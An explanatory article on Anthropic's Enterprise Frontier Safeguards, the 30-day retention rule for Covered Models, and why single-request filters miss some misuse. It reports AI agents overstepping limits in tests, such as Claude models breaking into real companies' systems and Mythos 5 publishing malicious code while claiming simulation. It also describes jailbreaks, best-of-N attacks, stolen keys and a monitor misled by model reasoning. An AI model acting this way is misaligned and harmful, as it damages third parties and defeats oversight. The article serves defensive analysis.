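# Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards: misuse monitoring for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with customer-held data

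## What are Enterprise Frontier Safeguards?

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is a system for detecting misuse of the most capable Claude AI models, made by the American company Anthropic. A business customer keeps a record of what its staff and software send to Claude, and of Claude's replies, in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated systems analyze that record for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, or traffic that suggests a stolen login. They send alerts about suspicious patterns to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to look at the text. Anthropic described this design in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* on 1 September 2026 and opened a public beta on 23 November.

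Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) lets business customers hold the stored record of their prompts and responses themselves. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and responses for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be stored for 30 days, because some attacks only show up when someone analyzes many requests together. This was difficult for many business customers, especially in regulated industries, who had arrangements under which Anthropic stored nothing. EFS gives them an alternative to that requirement.

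Separate filters check each request as it arrives, and EFS adds a second layer that checks the stored record. EFS does not make Claude refuse more often, and Anthropic says the EFS controls don't change the model's behavior, price or rate limits.

### The terms

If a lawyer at a bank pastes a draft contract into a tool built on Claude and asks which clauses are risky, the contract and the question together are the prompt. The list of clauses Claude returns is the response (Anthropic's documents also use "output" and "completion"). The tool reaches Claude through an API, an interface that lets one program call another.

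Data retention means storing prompts and responses after the user has received an answer. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider doesn't store them. Anthropic's *API and data retention* now distinguishes two kinds of ZDR, and Anthropic stores no prompts or responses under either. Under Legacy ZDR, the older kind, nobody else stores them for monitoring. Under EFS ZDR, the customer stores them, for example in its own cloud account, so that automated systems can check them for misuse.

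Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions even in the older arrangement. Anthropic may keep data where the law requires it, and it may keep content for up to two years if its automated safety systems have flagged it. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers. These classifiers are models that score text for signs of a given kind of harm.

A Covered Model is a Claude model that Anthropic has listed as needing extra safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a model qualifies if its abilities, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, are a substantial step up from earlier generations and raise the risk from misuse. By default, data from a Covered Model is retained for at least 30 days and then automatically deleted, unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires Anthropic to keep it longer. The rule applies on every platform that sells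 the model, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

A storage bucket is a named container for files in a cloud provider's storage service, such as Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that companies can now keep prompts and responses "on their own servers". This is loosely right, since the customer controls the account, but the machines belong to Amazon or Google. An encryption key is a secret value used to scramble stored text and make it readable again. A customer-managed key is one that the customer controls and can withdraw. SIEM (security information and event management) software collects and sorts alerts for a company's security team. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this software can also receive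 EFS alerts. These alerts contain no prompts or responses.

### Fable and Mythos

The models on the list belong to Anthropic's most capable tier, which it calls the Mythos class. Anthropic released the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under a program named Project Glasswing. Models in this class are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, a skill that both attackers and defenders can use.

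In June Anthropic began selling this level of capability to the general public by making two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from the same underlying model. Fable has classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (harvesting a model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier detects a request in one of these areas, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. At launch Anthropic said that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and that in the other sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

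Mythos goes to vetted organizations with some of those safeguards removed, depending on the customer's work. The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, while Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for biology researchers and keep the cyber ones. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) therefore probably simplifies a little in stating that the newest Mythos does not have Fable's safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) uses the phrase "different levels of safeguards", which is closer to how the company has run the two products.

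Anthropic designates Covered Models by capability. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same capability, so both are Covered Models. The same data retention default therefore applies to a retailer that uses Fable to clean up old code and a security firm that uses Mythos to look for vulnerabilities.

The current pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they produce text up to 30% faster than the 5.1 models, and in pre-release testing they formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (wrote it in a form a computer can check) in 30 hours. The price is $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Fable 5.2 is available to all users. Organizations must apply for Mythos 5.2 through one of two verification programs, one for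 cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

The data terms did not change with the new models, and Anthropic put both on the Covered Models list on the day of their release. Two days later, Cornelißen (2026) reviewed the documentation in *Fable 5.2 billiger, Claude Data kommt ungefragt*. Cornelißen noted that Fable 5.2 was 20% cheaper than version 5.1 but found that the 30-day requirement still applied, with no ZDR unless Anthropic expressly allowed it.

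### From the June rule to the November beta

Four dates matter, all of them in 2026:

- **9 June.** Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The 30-day rule takes effect the same day, as Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* records.
- **1 September.** Anthropic announces EFS alongside Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it had added to the Covered Models list the day before. It promises a rollout in phases, starting later in the fall.
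- **9 November.** Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, under the same 30-day default.
- **23 November.** The public beta of EFS opens.

After the June launch, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored it. Gangwar attributes the suspension to government directives.

EFS was still months from use on the September date, although Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the company as having "rolled out new privacy safeguards" that day. Anthropic promised eligible customers plain ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready, and it later extended the offer to Fable 5.2. The offer covers a customer's own internal business applications for a limited time, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it. At least by the company's own reasoning, the offer also reduced safety, because requests that nobody stores cannot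 be analyzed together. The monitoring behind the June rule therefore presumably did not run for these customers, though the filters on individual requests did.

This stopgap is probably also why some customers could get ZDR on Fable 5.2 from its first day, two weeks before the beta. GitHub (2026), whose coding assistant Copilot offers Claude models, told its users on 9 November that Fable 5.2 requires data retention by default and that certain eligible enterprises could have ZDR. Anthropic allows products built on Claude to pass the stopgap on to their own business customers, on agreed terms. GitHub's offer fits that description, so it is not evidence that EFS launched with the models.

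The beta launched on Monday 23 November, exactly two weeks after the release of the 5.2 models. Anthropic's own article on the beta has that date, and Bonifacic's story appeared the same day. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) followed on 24 November, and Pogorelec's report on the 25th.

### Who can get it, and who can ignore it

EFS is in public beta, but unlike most public betas, it is open only to organizations that Anthropic has confirmed are eligible. Anthropic has announced and documented the system, and any organization can request access through a form on the page *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. Anthropic uses the form to check eligibility and warns that submitting it does not guarantee access. Eligible organizations then receive instructions for getting started, Pogorelec reports.

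The beta runs on the Claude Platform (Anthropic's own service for developers), on the version of that platform sold through Amazon Web Services, on Amazon Bedrock and on Google Cloud. Customers who use Claude through Microsoft Foundry have to wait, although Anthropic included Foundry in its September announcement. Anthropic named only the Fable models in its temporary ZDR offer, but it also makes the Mythos models available under EFS ZDR to eligible organizations that already have access to them.

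Most people who use Claude are unaffected by this. Anthropic already stored conversations on the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max) before June, so the 30-day rule changed nothing for them or for businesses that never had ZDR. Those businesses can use Fable 5.2 today under their ordinary terms, and Anthropic tells them they have nothing to configure. At companies that have ZDR for their programmers, staff who use the Claude chat app through the Enterprise plan were already on standard retention. Customers keep their existing terms for Claude models that are not on the Covered Models list.

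If an organization with ZDR sends a request to Fable 5, a Covered Model, without changing its settings, the API returns an error with an instruction to switch on data retention. The organization can keep Legacy ZDR and use other Claude models, switch on 30-day retention for a single workspace (a separate section of its account) without affecting the others, or apply for EFS. Switching on retention takes a few clicks and the acceptance of some terms, while EFS requires Anthropic's approval, a storage bucket and people to answer the alerts.

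## Why did Anthropic require 30 days of data retention, and why did it offer an alternative?

Anthropic required data retention so that its automated systems could compare many requests. It offered an alternative because many regulated customers could not easily let an outside company store their text. By Anthropic's account, these customers generally accepted the security argument but disagreed with Anthropic about who should hold the record and whose staff should read it.

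### The rule of 9 June

Anthropic's list of Covered Models has grown from two models in June to six. The 30-day retention rule also applies to future models that are at least as capable, so a company that always wants the best Claude model should expect the rule to apply to each new release.

The rule affected only customers with zero data retention (ZDR). They had ZDR in API workspaces, in Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) through the Claude Enterprise plan, or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), a note from a research firm that advises large companies, warned that the rule overrode contracts these customers had already negotiated. If a company's data processing agreement promised zero retention, using a Mythos-class model voided that promise for the traffic sent to it. In June, customers could avoid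 the rule only by not using the models.

Where the stored data sat depended on how the customer bought Claude:

| Platform | Where the customer turns retention on | Who handles the stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform | In each workspace | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | In each workspace | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | In the Amazon cloud environment | Amazon |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | In the Google cloud environment | Google |
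| Microsoft Foundry | In each Azure subscription | Anthropic |

Foundry customers with zero data retention (ZDR) had the most cumbersome setup because they had to create a separate Azure subscription (a billing and access unit in Microsoft's cloud) just for these models. Google also sells a version of Claude that Anthropic manages, and Anthropic handles the data for that version.

On Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, Anthropic didn't hold the stored record even before EFS, but the customer didn't necessarily control it either. In June, Anthropic told Bedrock customers that retained data "stays in your AWS environment". By July it had shortened this to "stays in AWS", and its current documentation places the data in the cloud provider's environment. The later wording is more careful, because a record that Amazon keeps is different from a file in the customer's own storage bucket. For Bedrock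 customers, EFS therefore mostly adds control over the data.

### Who could read the data, and for how long

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the original text of the rule, let employees see a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer had requested access in writing. Even then, only a small group of approved reviewers could look, and their tools prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading the text. A tamper-proof log recorded each access, and reviewers could not suppress the record. Anthropic would delete conversations after 30 days unless it needed them for a safety investigation or had a legal duty to keep them.

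Eligible organizations could also use customer-managed keys and audit logs that showed when someone accessed their data. Anthropic was therefore already offering some companies control of their keys in June, before it presented this as part of EFS.

Anthropic loosened the text within weeks. The July version opens by stating that no Anthropic staff can read retained conversations by default. But it then gives a flag for "potential harm" as one example of when review can happen, whereas the June text said "potential serious harm" and gave a closed list. The July version also drops the sentence about tools that block copying, and it exempts from deletion any data that the automated systems have flagged, rather than only data in a safety investigation. That is a much lower threshold, since automated systems also flag harmless text by mistake.

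The new wording may reflect a change in Anthropic's practice or just a more accurate description of what it already did. Either way, a compliance officer who approved the rule based on the June text should reread it. Anthropic's own pages also differ slightly, since the Covered Models page still had the narrower exception for safety investigations as late as November.

Anthropic still promises never to train models on retained data without the customer's express permission. In June, Forrester recorded an assurance that the company would use the data only for safety. In September, Anthropic added that wanting to train on business data was not its reason for the retention rule. Customers with audit logs can check whether Anthropic staff have looked at their data, but they have no comparable way to check the promise about training.

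### Why 30 days?

Anthropic has never explained why it chose 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the company argues for storing data for "a meaningful period of time", but not for 30 days specifically.

Forrester pointed to a possible connection with the US government, writing that the window "lines up with" a White House executive order that created a voluntary framework for AI companies to share frontier models with the government before release. It concluded that safety monitoring and potential government visibility were now "adjacent concepts". The evidence for this connection is thin. The order, as Forrester describes it, covers models before release, while the retention rule covers what customers type after release, and Forrester cites no plan to hand customer data to anyone.

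Anthropic probably chose 30 days because it already used that period, and extended it to customers who had previously been exempt. In the settings page where a customer turns retention on, Anthropic labels the 30-day option "Standard data retention".

### What customers objected to

A company that handles other people's data often has to tell them which outside firms store it. If Anthropic begins to keep prompts for 30 days, a bank that uses Claude may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts. The bank must also satisfy its own internal rules for storing and auditing sensitive data. When Anthropic announced EFS, it said customers had described these problems.

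Customers also worried about who would read flagged text. Suppose a bank's lawyers use Claude to review the terms of an unannounced merger, and a classifier flags the conversation by mistake. Under the June rule, an Anthropic reviewer could open it. The bank may operate under rules that specify exactly who can see such information, and an Anthropic reviewer would not be among them. Anthropic lists privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports as material that raises this problem. The customers already had staff with the training and clearance to read it.

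The problems with notices and contracts start as soon as Anthropic stores the data, even if no human ever opens it. Help Net Security's summary, that customers objected only to the reviewer and not to review itself, therefore fits the merger example but not these problems. Anthropic says customers were also concerned about whether its automated monitoring would meet their regulators' standards.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the retention requirement left financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms "unable to adopt the models", because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Anthropic describes the effect more mildly, saying that many customers "found it difficult".

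The legal claim is too broad. The GDPR allows storage if there is a lawful basis and a limited period, among other conditions. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* explains that American healthcare companies that have signed this agreement, which US health privacy law requires when a vendor handles patient data, can use Covered Models through certain configurations. One is a version of the API built for that law, which uses encryption, access controls and audit logs and allows Anthropic to retain data. So when hospital groups avoided Fable 5, the reason was probably their own policies or contracts more often than a legal ban.

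Willing also mentions in passing that the rule led companies like Microsoft to restrict internal use. If true, that is striking because Microsoft sells Claude to its own cloud customers.

The best-documented complaint from a named executive is from Aaron Levie, chief executive of Box, which stores and manages documents for other companies. Constellation Research's *Box CEO Levie says model prices falling, excited about open weight options* quotes him from Box's second-quarter earnings call. Levie said that launching Fable without zero data retention reduced its adoption, because customers had to go through "separate exception handling" to use it. Box's criteria for making a model generally available on its platform include zero data retention, compliance requirements and the regions in which the model runs. Levie guessed that Anthropic would change its position because "they'll see it in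 the revenue".

He was right that Anthropic would change its position, but it is harder to say whether revenue was the reason, because Anthropic's announcement includes no figure for lost sales. His complaint shows that the rule affected more than Anthropic's direct customers. Box was worried about documents belonging to its own clients, who may never have signed anything with Anthropic.

Forrester similarly warned buyers that any software supplier could switch on Fable 5 overnight, before its customers had assessed the model. It advised companies to tighten their contracts on how suppliers handle, log and retain data when they pass it to another company's model.

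### The change of course

Before Anthropic announced the concession, Reuters reported on 20 August that the company planned to let business customers keep the required data in their own cloud infrastructure. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026), which cites the Reuters report, adds that this would not restore zero data retention, since a copy would still have to exist somewhere.

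Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September, saying it was responding to feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards". Axios reported that Anthropic also cut by 75% the cost of having Claude refer back to material it had already processed, and promised 85% fewer interventions by its safety filters on medical and biology questions. Axios also noted a wide expectation that Anthropic could file for a stock market listing that month. A company in that position has an interest in keeping banks as customers. This evidence is circumstantial, but it fits Levie's guess.

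Competition may also have mattered, because OpenAI had announced a system with a similar purpose in August. But Help Net Security reports that some of the banks' security chiefs had spent months working with Anthropic on the design, so the work must have begun before OpenAI's announcement, and the idea can't have come from it.

### Who helped to design it

Anthropic says it developed EFS with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and with more than 100 customers in industries including finance, healthcare, telecom, law and the public sector. It names Comcast, KPMG, Mastercard, Salesforce and Visa among the companies it worked with. It spoke with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system.

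These numbers cover conversations, not how many of the companies have agreed to use EFS or had previously refused to use Fable 5. Help Net Security calls the group self-selected and points out that feedback from large buyers isn't a survey of the market. Smaller companies probably had less input, which matters because EFS leaves each customer to investigate its own alerts, and a small company may have nobody to do it.

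The most detailed part of the consultation was with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC). Its members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Scott DePasquale, who runs ARC, said eight members, whom he did not name, worked with Anthropic to define what a systemically important bank would need. They had to settle who holds the data and the keys, what the automated review can see, and when a human may look.

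The design matches the objections fairly closely. Anthropic doesn't have to become another vendor that stores the record if it sits in the customer's own cloud account, and no Anthropic reviewer has to read privileged or non-public material if alerts go to the customer's staff. In September, Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options that a company could switch on as needed.

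The customers who commented publicly welcomed EFS. Munish Kumar Sharma, the chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, said EFS gave the bank "exactly what we asked for", with the logs in an environment the bank manages, under its own keys, while Anthropic runs the detection. The payments company Stripe said it would be able to use Covered Models while keeping conversation logs in its own Amazon environment. FIS, which supplies technology to financial institutions, liked that flags would go directly to its security team.

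All of these statements appeared in Anthropic's own announcement, before the phased rollout had begun, and several are in the future tense. They are good evidence that the design met these buyers' requests, but they don't show whether the monitoring catches attackers or how much work the alerts create. Some of the speakers also stand to gain commercially. Snowflake and the coding company Factory, for example, offer Claude models to their own customers and want to sell the newest ones to companies with strict data rules.

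When the beta opened in November, Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, also endorsed the design. Pogorelec quotes him as calling the balance between customer control and model safety critical to wider adoption in security-sensitive organizations like his own.

### Zero data retention in the meantime

The customers who had complained could not yet install the new safeguards on the day Anthropic announced them. In the meantime, qualifying organizations could use the Fable models, now including Fable 5.2, with temporary zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider contacts the organizations that qualify, and others can request it through a form.

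The offer is narrower than the old ZDR because it covers only internal business applications. A bank could use it for its analysts' research tool but presumably not for a public chatbot. Anthropic's usage policy still applies.

Anthropic has not set an end date for temporary ZDR. On 24 November, one day after the EFS beta opened, the Covered Models page still described it as available "for a limited time" and as a transition to EFS. Ending it now would leave customers who rely on it on Microsoft Foundry without a replacement, because EFS doesn't yet work there.

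### The rule still stands

The Stack, a technology news site, reported in September that customers must still store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, but can now do so in their own cloud. This is more accurate than Willing's headline about Anthropic dropping the retention requirement, which is easy to misread.

Anthropic's documentation in early December still requires 30-day retention for all six Covered Models. Legacy ZDR is unavailable for them unless Anthropic expressly authorizes it, which it presumably does mainly through the temporary offer. A company with Legacy ZDR that has neither the temporary offer nor access to EFS is in the same position as on 9 June.

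## Why is it not enough to check each request separately?

Some misuse consists of many requests that each look harmless, and a filter that judges one request at a time cannot detect the pattern across them. This is Anthropic's main argument for storing data. The argument is good for some kinds of misuse, such as stolen logins, but the filters are also strong and would have stopped the most serious incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

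### How the filters work

Fable's classifiers run on every request, during the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they check everything the model reads, including attached files, web search results and saved memory, so a document can trigger a block even when the question about it is harmless. They cover cybersecurity, biology, distillation and a narrow set of tasks in building large AI models.

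In the Claude apps, Opus 4.8 still answers blocked requests about offensive cybersecurity, but Opus 5 now answers those about biology and chemistry. Companies that use Fable through the API have to set up this fallback themselves. If they don't, a blocked request returns a refusal, usually labeled with the policy area, as described in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

Anthropic deliberately makes the classifiers too strict. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means the classifiers also block requests that are probably fine so that they are more likely to catch a disguised harmful one. Fable 5 launched with a much larger margin than any earlier model, so programmers and biologists get more false alarms.

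The filters still fail sometimes. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, and one led to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Amazon researchers had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls on both models. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same things, but it still trained a new classifier, which blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully immune to jailbreaks. It lists retroactive analysis of misuse patterns as a separate defense.

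Customers with Legacy ZDR have only the filters on individual requests, as Pogorelec notes.

### What a check on one request misses

An attacker probably gains little by splitting a task over several messages in the same chat, because the classifiers check everything the model reads. Splitting it over separate conversations is more effective. For example, an attacker might ask in one conversation which software a company runs, in another how that software handles logins, and in a third for a script to sort a list of accounts. An IT department might make all three requests in a normal week.

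Repetition is another problem. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. If each variation had a 1% chance of getting through (an invented number), 300 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Anthropic makes this more expensive by charging for some blocked requests, including those in biology. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests that the filter blocks before any output, which is fair to honest programmers but makes repeated attempts cheaper.

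Attackers can also spread their work over many accounts. Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played fake users. The network sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks through throwaway accounts. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and nothing in any single exchange revealed that the operators were deceiving people for money, so a stricter filter on each exchange would not have solved the problem.

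Stolen credentials matter most for EFS's intended customers. An API key is a secret code that identifies the account behind a request, so whoever steals one can use Claude under the owner's name and at the owner's expense. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys, which mixed the hacktivist's requests with the owners' own. Another group used one victim's key for roughly three weeks.

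A bank with ZDR is unlikely to attack anyone, but it still needs monitoring because its trustworthy-looking traffic makes its key worth stealing. A system can detect the theft only by comparing requests with the bank's normal traffic, and a single request doesn't show what is normal.

### An example with invented numbers

The arithmetic below is an illustration, not Anthropic's method. Suppose the odds that someone is misusing a given account are 1 to 100,000. Suppose also that each slightly suspicious request is twice as likely to come from a misuser as from an honest user. By Bayes' rule, each such request then doubles the odds:

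odds after *n* requests = (1 / 100,000) × 2ⁿ

One request leaves the odds at 1 to 50,000, far too low to justify blocking anyone. Ten requests bring them to about 1 to 98. Twenty linked requests multiply the original odds by about a million, giving roughly 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. A filter that evaluates each request separately would calculate odds of 1 to 50,000 every time, so it would never act.

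This multiplication assumes that each request is a separate piece of evidence, but real requests usually aren't. A security engineer testing her own company's systems may send twenty suspicious-looking requests in an afternoon. After the first, the other nineteen add little evidence, because they all have the same innocent explanation. If the twenty requests count as only four independent pieces of evidence, the odds of misuse are 1 to 6,250 rather than 10 to 1. Monitoring that ignores this will wrongly flag many security engineers. Even if the 91% were right, about 9 in 100 such alerts would concern innocent users, and under EFS the customer's staff would have to identify them.

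One could also reasonably object to storing the text at all, because the provider in the example only needs to keep one running score per account and could delete every prompt. Anthropic already keeps classifier results for ZDR customers, so it has some of what it would need. It also considers how trustworthy an account seems when it filters requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so even filtering isn't always based entirely on the single request.

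But a score can't show whether twenty requests provide separate pieces of evidence or repeat the same one. It also can't be used to search past requests for a kind of attack that was unknown when they came in. An investigator needs the text or at least a good summary of it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company summarizes each interaction and then analyzes the summaries together to find behavior that looks like a violation only in aggregate. Storing 30 days of summaries would probably expose less than storing 30 days of prompts. When Anthropic made its case for retention, it did not discuss whether summaries would be enough.

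### Evidence from real attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports roughly 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic noticed "suspicious activity" in mid-September and then discovered the campaign through an investigation. So Anthropic established the campaign's scale afterwards, presumably from stored records.

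The September 2026 threat report describes the larger case. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organizations in fields such as education, energy, healthcare and finance, as well as several government agencies. A lead AI agent divided the work among many other agents running in parallel. The operators saved target lists, stolen credentials and instructions between sessions so each new session could continue the campaign. Someone who saw only one session would have seen only a fragment of the campaign. The operators got into an education-technology company and a retailer, among others, before Anthropic banned the accounts.

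Pogorelec cites this operation to explain why EFS is needed. It is good evidence that attackers work across many sessions and agents, but weaker evidence for the retention rule, because the operators did not use the models the rule covers. All the cyber operations in the threat report ran on Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. That finding rests on a short record, because Fable was on sale for only about two months of the period the report covers, December 2025 to August 2026.

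The report's only case of misuse of a Mythos-class model is evidence that the filters work. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity abilities to improve its own models. It gave up after Fable's safeguards made the attempt less effective, and its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

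Anthropic also finds misuse in ways that don't require stored prompts. Its investigation of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from outside researchers. Anthropic looks at metadata, meaning information about the traffic rather than its text, to find the networks of fake accounts that other companies use to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba alone accounted for more than 151 million exchanges of this kind between May and July.

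### Agents that go further than their users wanted

EFS is also meant to catch AI agents that do harmful things nobody asked for. For example, an agent might exploit a software flaw to get into an internal database because that is the quickest way to finish a task. The user has done nothing wrong and the prompt is harmless, so the evidence is in the agent's actions, which may span many hours.

Anthropic found examples in its own tests. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The exercises required the models to break into a fictional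 company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after identifying its target as a real company, whereas an internal research model stopped once it identified its target as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, while maintaining in its written reasoning that everything was a simulation. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything.

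Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic needed stored transcripts to find the incidents, but the transcripts had existed for months before anyone did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, after the fact. The earliest of the three July cases dated from April, and the January case came to light in August. A search could not have found those cases if Anthropic had deleted the transcripts after 30 days. A 30-day record is therefore useful mainly if something analyzes it continuously.

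Anthropic had switched off its filters on individual requests for these tests, so the incidents don't show that such filters are inadequate. Anthropic later ran the cyber classifiers of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the three main transcripts. All of them triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

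Claude Code's auto mode, a filter that checks each action before the agent carries it out, did less well. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

A monitor with the complete record can still reach the wrong conclusion. Anthropic also tested the monitor it uses on its own internal work, which reads transcripts afterwards. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most worrying of the three, because it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5's reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

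The case for a second layer is stronger for Mythos than for Fable. The Project Glasswing partners use Mythos 5 without the cyber classifiers that would have ended these sessions. Agents can also overstep in ordinary programming, where a filter built for cyberattacks may not react. In simulated coding tasks that could only be finished by breaking out of the test environment, Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs. Mythos 5.1 never did, which suggests that better training can remove much of this problem before monitoring is needed.

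### Did stored data make the difference?

| Case | How Anthropic found it | Would checks on single requests have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organizations | Noticed suspicious activity, then investigated | Unknown |
| Campaign against about 50 organizations | Not published | Probably in part, because Fable's filters block many of these tasks |
| Hacktivist using stolen keys | Not published | Perhaps some of the attacks, but not the theft of the keys |
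| Fake dating apps | Probably through signs of account abuse | No |
| Copying of Claude's abilities by Chinese companies | Account metadata and classifiers | In part |
| Claude models entering real systems in tests | Searched stored transcripts | Yes, in the three main incidents |

The four test incidents are the only ones clearly discovered through stored text, and Fable's filters would have stopped at least three of them. The dating apps and the stolen keys are much better examples of what checking a single request misses, but Anthropic hasn't explained what role stored prompts played in finding them. A case in which Anthropic compared stored requests and caught misuse of a Mythos-class model that had got past the filters would settle the matter, but none has been published.

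Stored data is more certain to be useful after the first alarm, when someone has to find out which other organizations the attacker targeted, which intrusions succeeded and whom to warn. That is very hard if every prompt was deleted as soon as Claude answered it.

Anthropic has published no detection rate for cross-request monitoring. Its threat reports describe attackers it caught, so they don't show how many it missed. Separately, Anthropic counted 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It credits the bans to automated safeguards and human investigations but doesn't say how many came from each. A company deciding whether to store its data for this purpose therefore can't tell how many additional attacks the monitoring would catch.

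## Where do the prompts and responses go, and who can read them?

When a company uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the provider's computers process the readable text of each request at least twice, first to produce Claude's answer and again when the monitoring fetches the stored record from the customer's bucket to check for misuse. The customer holds the record in between. No employee of Anthropic or the cloud company should read it, but their software does, and the customer can check only part of what that software does with the text.

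### One request, step by step

Suppose a drug company has switched on every EFS control and uses Claude Fable 5.2 on the Claude Platform, which Anthropic runs. An analyst pastes in a report about a patient who fell ill after taking a new medicine and asks for a summary.

The company's software sends the prompt to Anthropic. Claude can't summarize encrypted text, so the prompt has to be readable in the memory of Anthropic's servers, even if the company encrypts the data it stores. Some descriptions of EFS leave out this step. The coding company Cognition said in a statement Anthropic published in September that customer data and identities "never leave our side", which can't be literally true of a prompt that Claude answers.

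While Claude works, Fable's classifiers check the request as usual. Anthropic presumably keeps the classifiers' results, as it does under Legacy ZDR, so even after deleting the text, it may still know that a request from this company scored high for biology.

Anthropic then sends the prompt and response to the customer's bucket as what it calls Sealed Safety Data. Pogorelec, citing Anthropic's article on the beta, reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

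That promise applies only once the transfer is complete. Until then, Anthropic holds the text of a request it has already answered. The delay could be seconds or hours. Neither Pogorelec nor Anthropic, in its general data retention documentation, gives a figure. Customers should also ask what happens when a delivery fails, for example if someone at the drug company changes the bucket's permissions by mistake. Anthropic would then have to hold the text for longer or lose part of the record.

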